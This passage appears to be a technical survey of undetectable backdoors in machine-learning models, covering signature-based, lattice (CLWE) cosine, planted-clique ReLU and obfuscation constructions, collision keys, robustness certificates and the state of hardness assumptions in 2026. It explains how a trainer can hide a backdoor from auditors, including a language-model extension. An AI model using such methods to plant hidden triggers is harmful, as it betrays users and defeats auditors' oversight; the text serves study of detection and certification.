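The hybrid argument depends on the auditor's ability to generate more samples of both kinds. Without that ability, a single extra sample can matter. For any polynomial number k, Goldreich and Sudan (1998), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, construct a distribution that efficient tests cannot tell from uniform randomness with k samples but can with k + 1. Each sample is a random point on a fixed, secret polynomial curve of degree k over a finite field. Only one such curve fits k + 1 points, so the test reconstructs it and checks whether its value at zero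 lies in an agreed half of the field. The secret curve always passes this check, while random points pass it half the time. The construction does not contradict the hybrid argument, because choosing a curve that fools every efficient test with only k points takes more than polynomial time.

A similar difficulty arises when a provider reuses a backdoor key, because the auditor cannot generate more models with a key it does not know. The hybrid argument then does not apply, so any proof of undetectability must address the reuse directly.

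### How the two standards overlap

The distance between honest and tampered models limits the advantage of every test, so if the distance is negligible, no efficient test can have more than a negligible advantage. For this reason, Goldreich calls statistically close distributions an uninteresting case of computational indistinguishability. If the distance tends to zero but is not negligible, an efficient test may still have more than a negligible advantage, because the best test may be easy to run. In the table, n is again the security parameter.

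| How tampering changes the models | Total variation distance | Best efficient advantage | Statistically undetectable | Computationally undetectable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponentially small shift | 2⁻ⁿ | At most 2⁻ⁿ | Yes | Yes |
| Easily visible mark on one tampered model in √n | 1/√n | 1/√n | Yes | No |
| Output of a secure generator in place of 2n random bits that the model file contains | At least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ | Negligible | No | Yes |
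| Easily visible mark on one tampered model in 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No | No |

Neither standard implies the other. The mark, which appears on one tampered model in √n, meets only the statistical standard, and the generator's output meets only the computational one. An auditor can also find the mark easily by pooling models. At n = 1,000,000, about 2,300 independent models from a dishonest provider are enough for a 90% chance of seeing the mark at least once.

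### A weak signal in 10,000 dimensions

In ordinary statistics, too, data can contain information that no efficient test can extract. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which data points vary most. In the sparse version, that direction involves only a few coordinates.

Suppose each data point has p = 10,000 coordinates. Without a signal, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A signal increases the variance along one hidden direction, which involves k = 50 coordinates equally, from 1 to 1 + θ. Here the signal strength θ is 1, so the variance doubles.

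An unbounded test can go through every set of 50 coordinates and look for an unusually large variance in some direction within the set. There are more than 10¹³⁵ such sets, and some will show a large variance by chance. The number of data points needed to rule out these false matches grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. It is of the order

$$k\ln(p/k) = 50\ln 200 \approx 265.$$

A simple efficient test measures the variance of each coordinate separately. The signal is spread over 50 coordinates, so it raises the variance of each from 1 to only 1.02. With N data points, the measured variances fluctuate by about √(2/N), and the largest of 10,000 such fluctuations is several times bigger. For a rise of 2% to stand out, N has to be of the order

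$$k^2\ln p = 2{,}500 \times 9.2 \approx 23{,}000.$$

Both figures leave out constant factors, so they show only how the requirements scale. Ordinary principal component analysis, which ignores sparsity, starts to work at these sizes with a little over 10,000 points, and more refined methods can work with fewer. For large p and suitably sparse signals, there is still a wide range of sample sizes at which the data contain enough evidence of the signal but no known efficient method finds it reliably. Goldwasser and colleagues use sparse principal component analysis for one of their backdoors by treating the rows of a network's weight matrix as the data points.

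### Planted clique

Berthet and Rigollet explained much of this gap in 2013 by a reduction from the planted clique problem, which is to tell two kinds of random graph apart. In the first, each pair of n vertices is joined with probability ½. The second is made the same way, but k randomly chosen vertices are then all joined to one another, forming a planted clique. The reduction turns the graph into a data set in which the clique's members become the coordinates that vary together. An efficient test for sparse signals well inside the gap would therefore yield an efficient test for planted cliques.

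With 10,000 vertices, the largest clique that occurs by chance has about 20 members. An exhaustive search would therefore reveal a planted clique of 50, but known efficient methods need a clique of the order of √n, which is 100 here. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), decades of effort have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques that grow more slowly than √n.

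The evidence that no efficient algorithm works on small planted cliques comes mainly from restricted families of algorithms. Researchers have proved that several of these families fail, including local random searches, algorithms that use only averages over the data, tests based on low-degree polynomials, and a powerful family of convex relaxations called sum-of-squares. This is suggestive, but an algorithm outside these families might succeed. For example, algorithms that use only averages also fail to learn a hidden parity (whether the sum of an unknown set of bits is odd or even), but Gaussian elimination solves that problem easily.

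The planted clique conjecture is also weaker than the cryptographic standard in two ways. First, an exhaustive search for a clique slightly larger than chance would produce takes about n^(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Second, the conjecture rules out only reliable efficient detection, whereas computational indistinguishability requires every efficient test to have a negligible advantage. In the example, planting the clique adds about 600 edges, and the number of edges in a random graph has a standard deviation of about 3,500, so even counting edges gives an advantage of about 0.07. In general, this advantage is of the order of k²/n, which tends to zero for small cliques but is not negligible when k is at least a constant.

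### Learning With Errors and its continuous version

Lattice problems provide a stronger basis. In the Learning With Errors problem (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced, someone chooses a secret list of numbers and publishes approximate equations about it. For example, with the secret (3, 5) and arithmetic modulo 17, the random coefficients (4, 9) give 4·3 + 9·5 = 57, which leaves remainder 6. If a small random error changes the 6 to a 7, the published sample is (4, 9) together with 7. The task is to distinguish such samples from completely random numbers. If the equations were exact, Gaussian elimination would find the secret from about as many equations as there are unknowns, but when they contain errors, it enlarges the errors until they hide the solution.

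A lattice is the grid of points obtained by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. Regev gave a quantum reduction from hard lattice problems to LWE. One is to decide whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is below a given length or longer than that length by a polynomial factor. Another is to find a full set of independent vectors that are all close to the shortest possible. An efficient algorithm for random LWE samples would therefore yield an efficient quantum algorithm for these problems on every lattice, including the hardest. Planted clique has no comparable guarantee that random instances are as hard as the worst ones.

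The continuous version, CLWE, due to Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang, replaces whole numbers with real ones and so suits the weights of a network. A sample is a vector in d dimensions. It comes either from a standard normal distribution or from one with hidden layers. In the layered case, the sample's coordinate t along a secret direction has density

$$p(t) \;\propto\; e^{-t^2/2}\sum_{j\in\mathbb{Z}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(j-\gamma t)^2}{2\beta^2}\right),$$

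while all directions at right angles to it are exactly normal. The samples lie in thin parallel layers at a distance of 1/γ from one another, with a thickness set by the noise level β. Researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

Anyone who knows the secret direction can measure t and check whether γt is close to a whole number. When β is small, a few samples are enough to detect the layers. Along a direction that is off by an angle of more than roughly 1/γ, the layers blur together and the samples look normal. In 100 dimensions with γ = 20, fewer than one direction in 10¹²⁸ is close enough, so a random search has almost no chance of finding one.

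Collins and colleagues summarise the evidence that no other efficient method works either. Bruna and colleagues gave a quantum reduction from worst-case lattice problems to CLWE, and Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan later gave a direct reduction from ordinary LWE to CLWE. The assumption covers any polynomial number of samples with the same hidden direction. The hybrid argument could not establish this, because an auditor who does not know the direction cannot generate more samples.

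Hardness depends on the noise. Suppose β were zero, and take d + 1 samples. In d dimensions they must satisfy a linear relation, whose coefficients λᵢ are easy to compute. Each sample's value of γt is an unknown whole number zᵢ, and these numbers satisfy the same relation, so the sum of all λᵢzᵢ is zero. The Lenstra-Lenstra-Lovász (LLL) lattice-reduction algorithm can find such whole numbers in polynomial time if the coefficients are precise enough. Solving linear equations then gives the hidden direction. With noise, the sum is only approximately zero, and many wrong lists of whole numbers come just as close. The attack still works in polynomial time when the noise is exponentially small in the dimension, but the hardness results use much larger noise, which shrinks only polynomially.

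These results describe what happens as the number of dimensions grows, and they give no guarantee at any particular size. Collins and colleagues compare this to factoring, which seems hard in general although many individual numbers are easy to factor. Their implementation used at most 128 dimensions, with a secret spread over at most 40 of them, and they did not check those sizes against any known threshold for hardness.

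### Where the assumptions stand in December 2026

AI systems settled several long-standing conjectures in complexity theory in October 2026, but none of these results breaks an assumption discussed here. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, simplifying and strengthening a proof by an internal Anthropic model, refuted two hypotheses about running times. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Both problems already had polynomial-time algorithms, whereas undetectability requires that no polynomial-time test exists, whatever its exponent.

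OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from the same month, implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard for many optimisation problems. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, whereas the assumptions behind one-way functions, planted clique and LWE require random instances to be hard. NP-hardness is not known to guarantee that.

The lattice results that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 come closer. One of the four papers describes a quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, variants of LWE with extra algebraic structure that makes encryption faster. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that its running time is quasi-polynomial under a certain scaling, slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of the encryption standards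 built on these problems. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the 2022 backdoor paper, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

The case for CLWE's hardness rests on general lattices and plain LWE, which lack the extra structure. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the work lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured ones. The assumption behind the CLWE backdoor is therefore slightly stronger, though that could change. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, expects researchers to improve the attack soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant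 Encryption*. An extension to plain LWE would weaken the case for CLWE, and a polynomial-time version would remove it for auditors with quantum computers.

The assumption that one-way functions exist is harder to refute, because it requires only one secure candidate. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks from July on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the cipher AES. These attacks weaken individual designs but don't affect any system in production or many of the other candidates. The planted clique assumption hasn't been refuted either. The September 2026 paper on the problem improves algorithms for cliques of order √n, which efficient algorithms could already find, and nobody has announced a polynomial-time algorithm for smaller ones.

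The three assumptions deserve different degrees of confidence. If LWE is hard, one-way functions exist, so a proof that needs only one-way functions is at least as safe as one that needs LWE. Planted clique is the least secure of the three. The evidence for it is failed attempts to refute it and limits on restricted algorithms, and the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses had also survived many years of failed attempts. If any of these assumptions fails, an auditor who has kept the delivered file can test the file again.

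## Backdoors that only an inefficient test could detect

Goldwasser and colleagues were the first to design backdoors for machine-learning models that rely on the limits of an auditor's computing time. One of their constructions works with any training procedure but assumes that the auditor cannot see the weights. Two others stay hidden even from an auditor who reads every weight, but they apply only to simple networks with a random first layer.

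### A signature check that queries cannot reveal

In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a private signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a new valid signature, even when given signatures on many messages of its choice. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

The first theorem states that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a tampered counterpart that no efficient black-box auditor can distinguish from it. A tampered model gives the same output as an honest one unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case the holder of the signing key controls the output. If signatures are n bits long, the key holder has to change at most n + 1 coordinates of an input, so inputs must have more coordinates than that. Signatures in common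 use are several hundred bits long, so an image has room for one, but a loan application with five short fields probably does not.

The proof shows that an auditor who could detect the backdoor could be used to forge signatures. Suppose an efficient auditor distinguishes the tampered model from an honest one with advantage a. The two models give identical answers until a query contains a valid signature, so the auditor must submit one with probability at least a. A forger can therefore train an honest model, answer the auditor's queries with it, and check each query against the public verification key. This forger is efficient and succeeds with probability at least a, so a must be negligible. Similar reasoning shows that the backdoor has a negligible effect on the model's accuracy, because if ordinary data contained valid signatures with more than negligible probability, anyone could forge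 signatures by sampling data.

An auditor who can read the weights still cannot find an input on which the tampered model differs from the original, because that would also require a forgery. But the network contains a signature check, which honest training would not have produced. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check in this construction. They show that a lattice-based check fits into four layers, so it need not make a deep network any deeper, but they could not prove that it looks natural.

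A computationally unbounded auditor can try every possible input and find all those on which the signature check overrides the model, even without access to the weights.

### Non-replicability

A customer who buys one "cleaned" loan application might compare it with the original and learn how to clean others. The signature-based backdoor prevents this, and Goldwasser and colleagues call that property non-replicability.

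The definition of non-replicability compares two attackers who both have the tampered model but not the key. One may also submit inputs of its choice and receive a backdoored version of each. Each attacker must produce two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker who sees backdoored examples, some efficient attacker who sees none succeeds equally often, up to a negligible difference.

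The definition has to be comparative because many classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find. It also bars the attacker from returning a backdoored input it was given. Otherwise the attacker could pair that input with a nearby one and claim to have found the pair itself.

In the proof for signatures, the attacker without examples creates its own key pair, installs the verification key in a copy of the model, and generates all the backdoored examples itself. It then runs the other attacker on this copy. The resulting pair of inputs cannot depend on a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery. It must be an ordinary adversarial example, which works on the delivered model too.

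### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a fast approximation to kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. The resulting classifier is a network with one hidden layer of m cosines,

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Here gᵢ is a row of random weights, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is its inner product with x, and bᵢ is a random shift. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. In an honest model, every entry of every gᵢ is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution.

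In a tampered model, the rows gᵢ follow a sparse version of the "Gaussian pancakes" distribution from continuous learning with errors (CLWE). The backdoor key is a vector ω of length 2√k with only k nonzero entries, where k = d^(1/c), d is the number of input coordinates, and c is a constant chosen by the trainer. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ almost always lies extremely close to a half-integer, such as −0.5 or 3.5, when the row is tampered, whereas its fractional part is practically uniform when the row is honest.

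Because the features use a cosine, this regularity lets someone with the key reverse the sign of all m features at once, and so reverse the decision, by changing k coordinates and moving the input a distance of 2√k. This works on any input whose weighted sum is not too close to zero.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient white-box auditor can distinguish these models from honest ones if certain worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Both trainers follow the same efficient procedure once they have the rows, so an efficient test that could tell the models apart could also tell the rows apart. The theorem covers any data distribution and any efficient method of training the output weights. It also holds if the auditor has the training data and the trainer's random numbers, because those numbers are the rows.

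Making the change to the input smaller weakens the security guarantee. With d = 10,000 and c = 2, the key involves k = 100 coordinates and moves the input by 20. With c = 4, it involves k = 10 coordinates and moves the input by about 6. But the proof relies on the hardness of CLWE in k dimensions, and a lattice problem in 10 dimensions is easy. The theorem guarantees security for any fixed c as d grows, which gives little assurance for a network with 10,000 inputs.

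An auditor with unlimited computing power can search for the key. Suppose that d = 10,000, k = 100 and m = 10,000, and that each tampered row's inner product with the key is within 0.01 of a half-integer. The auditor can check a grid of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate vectors, at least one of which is close enough to the key that its inner products with all 10,000 rows are within 0.015 of half-integers. For an honest network, each candidate passes this check with probability about 0.03¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, so the chance that any candidate passes is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. The total variation distance between the honest and tampered distributions is therefore practically 1.

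Unlike the signature-based backdoor, this one is easy to replicate. Anyone who has an original input and its altered version can recover the key and use it on every other input. The bank could also use the key to prove that the backdoor exists, by computing all the inner products and seeing that they cluster around half-integers.

### Why spectral tests miss the layers

Spectral tests look for a direction in which the data vary more or less than they should. Such a test could detect tampering from the rows of a cosine network only if the variance along the key were unusual, but that variance is almost exactly 1, as in every other direction.

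The density along the key is a series of narrow bumps under a normal curve. If the key has length γ and the noise level is β, the spread within the bumps contributes β²/(β² + γ²) to the variance and the spread between them contributes γ²/(β² + γ²), for a total of 1. This total leaves out a correction that arises because the bumps sample the normal curve at separate points. For a key of length 20, the correction is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, whereas a variance estimated from 10,000 rows is typically off by about 0.014.

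Higher moments agree almost as well, so a test based on skewness or any other low power of the weights also fails. The difference shows up only in a rapidly oscillating function of the weights along the right direction, which the auditor doesn't know. Goldwasser and colleagues cite lower bounds for closely related problems, which show that algorithms using only averages over the data need more than polynomial resources. These bounds don't depend on the lattice assumption, but they cover only restricted families of tests, whereas the reduction from lattice problems covers all efficient tests, including spectral ones.

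### Random ReLU networks

The third result concerns a simpler network built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. The network averages m of them and compares the average with a threshold τ:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(-\tau + \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(0,\langle g_i,x\rangle)\Big).$$

Honest rows are again standard normal. Tampered rows have variance 1 + θ along a secret direction with k = d^α nonzero entries, where α is below ½. Finding that direction is the sparse principal component problem, so the backdoor's security depends on the planted clique conjecture. The backdoor can only turn negative decisions into positive ones. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch the proof and say that they did not try to optimise the construction.

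Here the variance along the key really is higher, but spectral tests miss it because of random fluctuations. With as many rows as input coordinates, these fluctuations alone produce directions with a measured variance of almost 4, so if θ is 0.5, a direction with true variance 1.5 does not stand out. An unbounded auditor can examine every set of k coordinates separately, where the fluctuations are much smaller.

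The claim nevertheless needs a correction, because it allows θ to be a constant while m grows in proportion to d, and simple tests work in that range. One test adds up the squares of all the weights. With m = d and θ = 0.5, it has an advantage of about 0.14, however large the network is. Measuring the variance of each coordinate separately does even better in large networks. This needs on the order of k² ln(d)/θ² rows, and for α below ½, a large enough network has more rows than that.

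Choudhary and colleagues state the hardness assumption with a tighter condition, that θ be much smaller than k√(ln(d)/m). When m is proportional to d and α is below ½, θ must therefore tend to zero. Even then, the result does not meet the cryptographic standard, because the advantage from the sum of squares shrinks only in proportion to θ. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the best efficient advantage tends to zero but is not negligible.

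Two papers from 2026 extend the sparse-direction approach to modern image classifiers, including Vision Transformers. Choudhary and colleagues prove undetectability relative to weights with added noise, while Eggen and colleagues conjecture it for their method.

### How much the key adds

The 2022 definition sets no limit on what outsiders can do without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the CLWE backdoor's strength is below one, meaning that an efficient outsider can outperform the key holder. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

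A short calculation makes the objection plausible. For honest random rows, the correlation between the cosine features of two inputs at distance r is

$$e^{-2\pi^2 r^2}.$$

At distance 1 this is about three in a billion, so changing a single coordinate by 1 produces features almost unrelated to the original ones. If no training data lie nearby, the output is then about equally likely to be positive or negative, and an outsider who tries a few such changes will usually find one that reverses the decision. In the example with 10,000 inputs, using the key moves the input a distance of 20 and changes 100 coordinates.

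Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their changes, of about d^ε for a small ε, are much smaller than those behind natural adversarial examples, which they put at about √d. But the √d comes from theorems showing that any non-trivial classifier has an adversarial example within roughly that distance. It is therefore an upper limit, and a particular classifier may have much closer adversarial examples.

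The ReLU backdoor has a similar weakness. An honest network's average feature depends almost entirely on the input's length, and is about 0.40 for an input of length 1. The analysis takes the threshold to be at most 1. The claim requires the key holder to change the input by more than 1/θ, or more than twice its length when θ = 0.5. A change of length 2.5 along the key raises the average to about 1.28. But the same change in almost any other direction also crosses the threshold, raising the average to at least 1.07, and lengthening the input by 2.5 raises it to 1.40.

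The indistinguishability theorem for cosine networks still holds despite these objections. It shows that a trainer can hide structure in weights that an auditor reads in full, but it does not show that this structure gives the trainer any power that outsiders lack. The signature-based backdoor does give the trainer such power when the honest model is robust, because then no efficient outsider can find any of the inputs that the signing key makes available.

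### The argument about robustness certificates

Suppose a training procedure produces only classifiers without adversarial examples, meaning that no change below a certain size alters the decision on any valid input. Suppose also that this procedure has an undetectable backdoor triggered by changes below that size. Then a tampered classifier has an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from a classifier that has none. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness.

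Suppose an efficient certifier examines a model and either certifies it as robust or declines to. If it never certifies a model that has adversarial examples, it declines every tampered model. Because tampered and honest models are computationally indistinguishable, it must also decline all but a negligible fraction of honest models. The certifier is therefore useless for this training procedure, even though all of the procedure's honest models are robust.

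If some efficient certifier never errs and accepts a noticeable fraction of a procedure's honest models, that procedure has no undetectable backdoor within the certified distance. Such certifiers exist for some networks, including those whose weights yield a proven bound on how fast the output can change. The reasoning of Goldwasser and colleagues applies only to robust learning algorithms that have an undetectable backdoor, although they say it applies to all conceivable ones. Whether an algorithm has such a backdoor depends on what information the certifier has access to.

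For black-box certifiers the obstacle is unconditional apart from the existence of one-way functions, because the signature theorem covers every training procedure. Take a "classifier" that rejects every loan. It has no adversarial examples, while its tampered version has one near every application, and no efficient series of queries reveals the difference. A certifier that reads the weights has no trouble with the honest version, which visibly ignores its input. (A client can also smooth the model's outputs itself and certify the altered classifier, which is a different task.)

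The 2022 theorems do not supply a convincing example for white-box certifiers. The theorem for cosine networks allows the trainer to use a robust method for the output weights, but the network as a whole can still have adversarial examples. Christ and Gunn object that outsiders can find these examples with less computation than the key holder needs. The assumption that honest models have no adversarial examples therefore fails.

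A certificate could guarantee that a model has no adversarial examples, or only that no efficient outsider can find any. If the honest model is robust, its signature-backdoored version meets only the weaker guarantee, because it has adversarial examples that can't be found efficiently without the key. The bank needs the stronger guarantee, since the threat comes from the provider, who holds the key.

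Statistical closeness would rule this out, because any flaw would then be about equally common in tampered and honest models. Here every tampered model has an adversarial example near some valid input and no honest model does, so the total variation distance is 1, and an unbounded auditor can tell the two apart by checking every input. In the statistically undetectable construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, by contrast, honest networks also contain the pairs of inputs that the key exploits.

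### Backdoors in obfuscated networks

Kalavasis and colleagues obtain white-box undetectability for a much wider range of models, because their honest trainer may use any training method before obfuscating the network. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, an efficient randomised procedure. No efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. Cryptographers define the procedure for Boolean circuits, and Kalavasis and colleagues apply it to neural networks by converting networks to circuits and back.

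This guarantee alone does not hide a backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues had already noted, because a backdoored model and an honest one compute different functions. Cryptographers usually solve this problem with an intermediate program that contains a branch no input can reach. The intermediate program computes the same function as the honest one, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. Pseudorandomness then hides whether a secret input can reach the branch. This second step is why a theorem of this kind needs one-way functions as well as obfuscation.

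The theorem is that if both exist, every procedure of the form "train, then obfuscate" has a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The honest model must be obfuscated too, because the guarantee covers only comparisons between obfuscated programs. An obfuscated program may still look different from an ordinary trained network. Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the result to language models by further assuming that information can be hidden in ordinary-looking text.

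| Backdoor | Honest model | Main assumption | Access it withstands | Non-replicable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature check | Any | One-way functions | Black-box | Yes |
| Cosine network | Random first layer, trained output weights | Hard lattice problems | White-box | No |
| ReLU network | Random first layer, trained threshold | Planted clique | White-box, for small θ and with an advantage that only tends to zero | No |
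| Obfuscated network | Any, followed by obfuscation | One-way functions and obfuscation | White-box | Yes |

The obfuscation theorem also provides the white-box example that the certificate argument lacked. If the first stage produces robust classifiers, their obfuscated versions are equally robust, because obfuscation preserves the function. No efficient certifier, even one that reads all the weights, can then distinguish them from backdoored versions. This result applies only to clients who accept obfuscated models.

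### Why obfuscation cannot be statistically secure

An efficient obfuscator for general programs is very unlikely to produce outputs that are close in total variation distance, so the theorem probably cannot be strengthened by using one. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) showed that an efficient obfuscator with this statistical security would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse to its second level, even if it handled only 3-CNF formulas, which are lists of conditions with three variables each. The hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger classes of problems that starts with P and NP, and most complexity theorists believe that it never stops growing.

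*The Final Nail in the Coffin of Statistically-Secure Obfuscator* (Volkovich, 2021) gives a short proof of a slightly stronger statement. The proof considers whether any assignment of variables satisfies a 3-CNF formula C, and compares C with a standard formula of the same size that is plainly unsatisfiable.

1. If C is unsatisfiable, the two formulas compute the same function, since both are always false. Their obfuscations are statistically close, so at least one file can result from either formula.
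2. If C is satisfiable, the formulas compute different functions. An obfuscator that never makes mistakes cannot turn both into the same file.

Therefore, if the obfuscator produces the same file from the two formulas, using one random string for each, those two strings prove that C is unsatisfiable. The proof is short, and anyone can check it by running the obfuscator twice. Every unsatisfiable formula would have such a proof, so NP would equal coNP, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy even further.

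The argument only requires the distance in the first case to be below 1, so even a very weak form of statistical security has this consequence. Volkovich also covers obfuscators that sometimes get the function wrong. If the error rate is ε and the distance is at most δ, the hierarchy still collapses whenever (1 − 2ε)² exceeds δ. So unless the hierarchy collapses, an obfuscator with a 10% error rate cannot achieve a distance below 0.64.

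These results depend on the obfuscator being efficient. An obfuscator with unlimited time can replace each program with the alphabetically first of the smallest programs that compute the same function. Equivalent programs then yield identical files, which gives perfect statistical security. For some restricted kinds of program, an efficient algorithm can do something similar. Goldwasser and Rothblum's example is ordered decision diagrams, which read each input bit at most once and in a fixed order.

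Even a perfect obfuscator would not hide the backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues from an unbounded auditor. Obfuscation preserves what a program computes, so the auditor could run the model on every possible input and find the ones that trigger the backdoor.

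## Backdoors that no test can reliably detect

Bogdanov and colleagues showed at ICML 2026 that a backdoor can meet the statistical standard without obfuscation. In their theorem, a dishonest trainer changes only how it draws the random numbers in a network's first layer, and the backdoor key exploits a weakness that honest networks also have. Finding that weakness from the weights would require solving a lattice problem.

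### Three constraints on the network

The theorem covers feedforward networks that meet three conditions. The first condition is that the initial layer multiplies the n input numbers by an m × n matrix A, where m is smaller than n. The entries of A are independent draws from the standard normal distribution and stay fixed during training. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, such a matrix approximately preserves the distances within any fixed and not too large set of points, up to an overall scale, so the later layers can learn from m numbers instead of n.

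Secondly, the later layers must neither magnify differences greatly nor wipe them out. If g is the function that they compute together, there must be positive constants L and U with

$$L\,\|u-v\| \;\le\; \|g(u)-g(v)\| \;\le\; U\,\|u-v\|$$

for all u and v. The ratio U/L is the distortion of g. A network satisfies this condition if its activation functions are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, and if its weight matrices are well-conditioned, meaning that no matrix stretches some directions far more than others. The condition excludes every later layer with fewer outputs than inputs, because such a layer sends some distinct vectors to the same place. An ordinary image classifier has to shrink its data to a handful of class scores, so it usually fails. Embedding models fit better. They turn each input into a list of numbers, and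 similar inputs get nearby lists.

The third condition is that inputs consist of whole numbers between −B and B, as pixel intensities do. Without this condition, anyone could use linear algebra to quickly find a nonzero vector x with Ax = 0, which exists because A has more columns than rows. Adding x to an input would leave the first layer's output exactly unchanged. The condition blocks this method because the entries of x are generally not whole numbers, and scaling them up until they nearly are makes them too large.

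Bogdanov and colleagues point to precedents for each condition and suspect that the Gaussian assumption could be relaxed. But most large models in use train their first layer and compress their data again later, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### Collisions and backdoor strength

Unlike the 2022 keys, the 2026 key allows a large change to the input that leaves the output almost where it was. A pair of distinct inputs x and x′ is δ-colliding for a model M if

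$$\|M(x') - M(x)\| \le \delta.$$

The key is a vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1, and x + z collides with x for every input x. When n = 784, z has Euclidean length 28. A random change of that length would move the output of a 256-row first layer by about 448, while adding the key moves it far less. Because the first layer is linear, multiples of the key also work, though their effect on the output grows in proportion.

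Such collisions matter in systems that compare inputs, such as one that checks whether a new image resembles any on a list. The key holder can cover an image in a noise-like pattern that would be obvious to a person, and the system still treats it as the original. Bogdanov and colleagues mention false negatives and planted false positives in sensitive systems. But the key provides only one pattern, so it does not let the holder make two chosen images collide or turn a rejected loan into an approved one. The paper leaves stronger forms of control as an open question. Anyone who sees both an input and its altered version can copy the key by subtracting one from the other.

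Backdoor strength measures how much the key adds. Let δ₀ be the output distance that the key holder can guarantee for every input. Let δ₁ be a distance such that no efficient outsider, even one who reads all the weights, can find a single pair of inputs whose outputs are that close, except with negligible probability. The strength is δ₁/δ₀, and the backdoor is meaningful only if this ratio exceeds 1. The 2022 cosine backdoor does not meet this condition. The definition has to be limited to efficient outsiders because an unbounded one could find z by trying all 2ⁿ sign patterns.

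### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose that m grows as a fixed power of n, but more slowly than n itself. Then every efficient training procedure that meets the three conditions has an efficient tampered counterpart with

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(H,T) = \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\delta_1}{\delta_0} = \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\cdot\,U/L}\right).$$

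The tildes hide logarithmic factors and, in the second formula, an arbitrarily small power of m. Only the second formula depends on a hardness assumption, which concerns lattice problems.

Both guarantees improve as the first layer compresses more. Doubling n/m squares the factor 2^(n/m) and reduces the bound on the distance by a factor of about 1.4. The denominator includes √(nm) because outsiders can change a single input number by 1, which moves each first-layer output by only about 1, whereas the key changes all n numbers at once. The key gives an advantage only if the exponential factor is large enough to offset this difference.

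Depth also weakens the backdoor, at least in the proof. A leaky ReLU with the common slope of 0.01 can increase the distortion by a factor of 100, and offsetting one such layer requires raising n/m by about 6.6. Enough compression can make up for this. In one of the paper's settings, m is √n and the depth is the fourth root of n, so a million inputs means 1,000 rows and about 32 layers. The activation functions could then reduce the backdoor's strength by a factor of 10⁶⁴, from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰¹).

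Numbers of this size require extremely precise weights. The proof allows polynomially many bits per weight, but common formats use 32 or fewer. Rounding a matrix to 32-bit numbers shifts each first-layer output by very roughly one part in 50 million of its typical size, and the collisions can't be closer than these rounding errors. In a network stored this way, rounding limits the key long before the theorem does.

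### Why honest networks contain the same collisions

The simplest case is a first layer with one row, which is a list of n random numbers. A key for it is a choice of signs that makes the signed sum almost zero, or equivalently a division of the list into two groups with almost equal totals. A list of 100 numbers allows 2¹⁰⁰ choices of signs, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and nearly all the resulting sums lie between −40 and 40. The sums are so closely spaced that the one closest to zero is typically around 10⁻²⁹, even if nobody has planted a key.

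When A has m rows, a single choice of signs must balance m lists at once. Let κ be the required closeness, so that every coordinate of Az must be at most κ√n in size. A random sign vector satisfies this in one row with probability q, which is about 0.8κ when κ is small, and in all rows with probability qᵐ. Write N for the number of sign vectors that satisfy it for a given matrix. On average over honest matrices,

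$$\mathbb{E}[N] = 2^n q^m.$$

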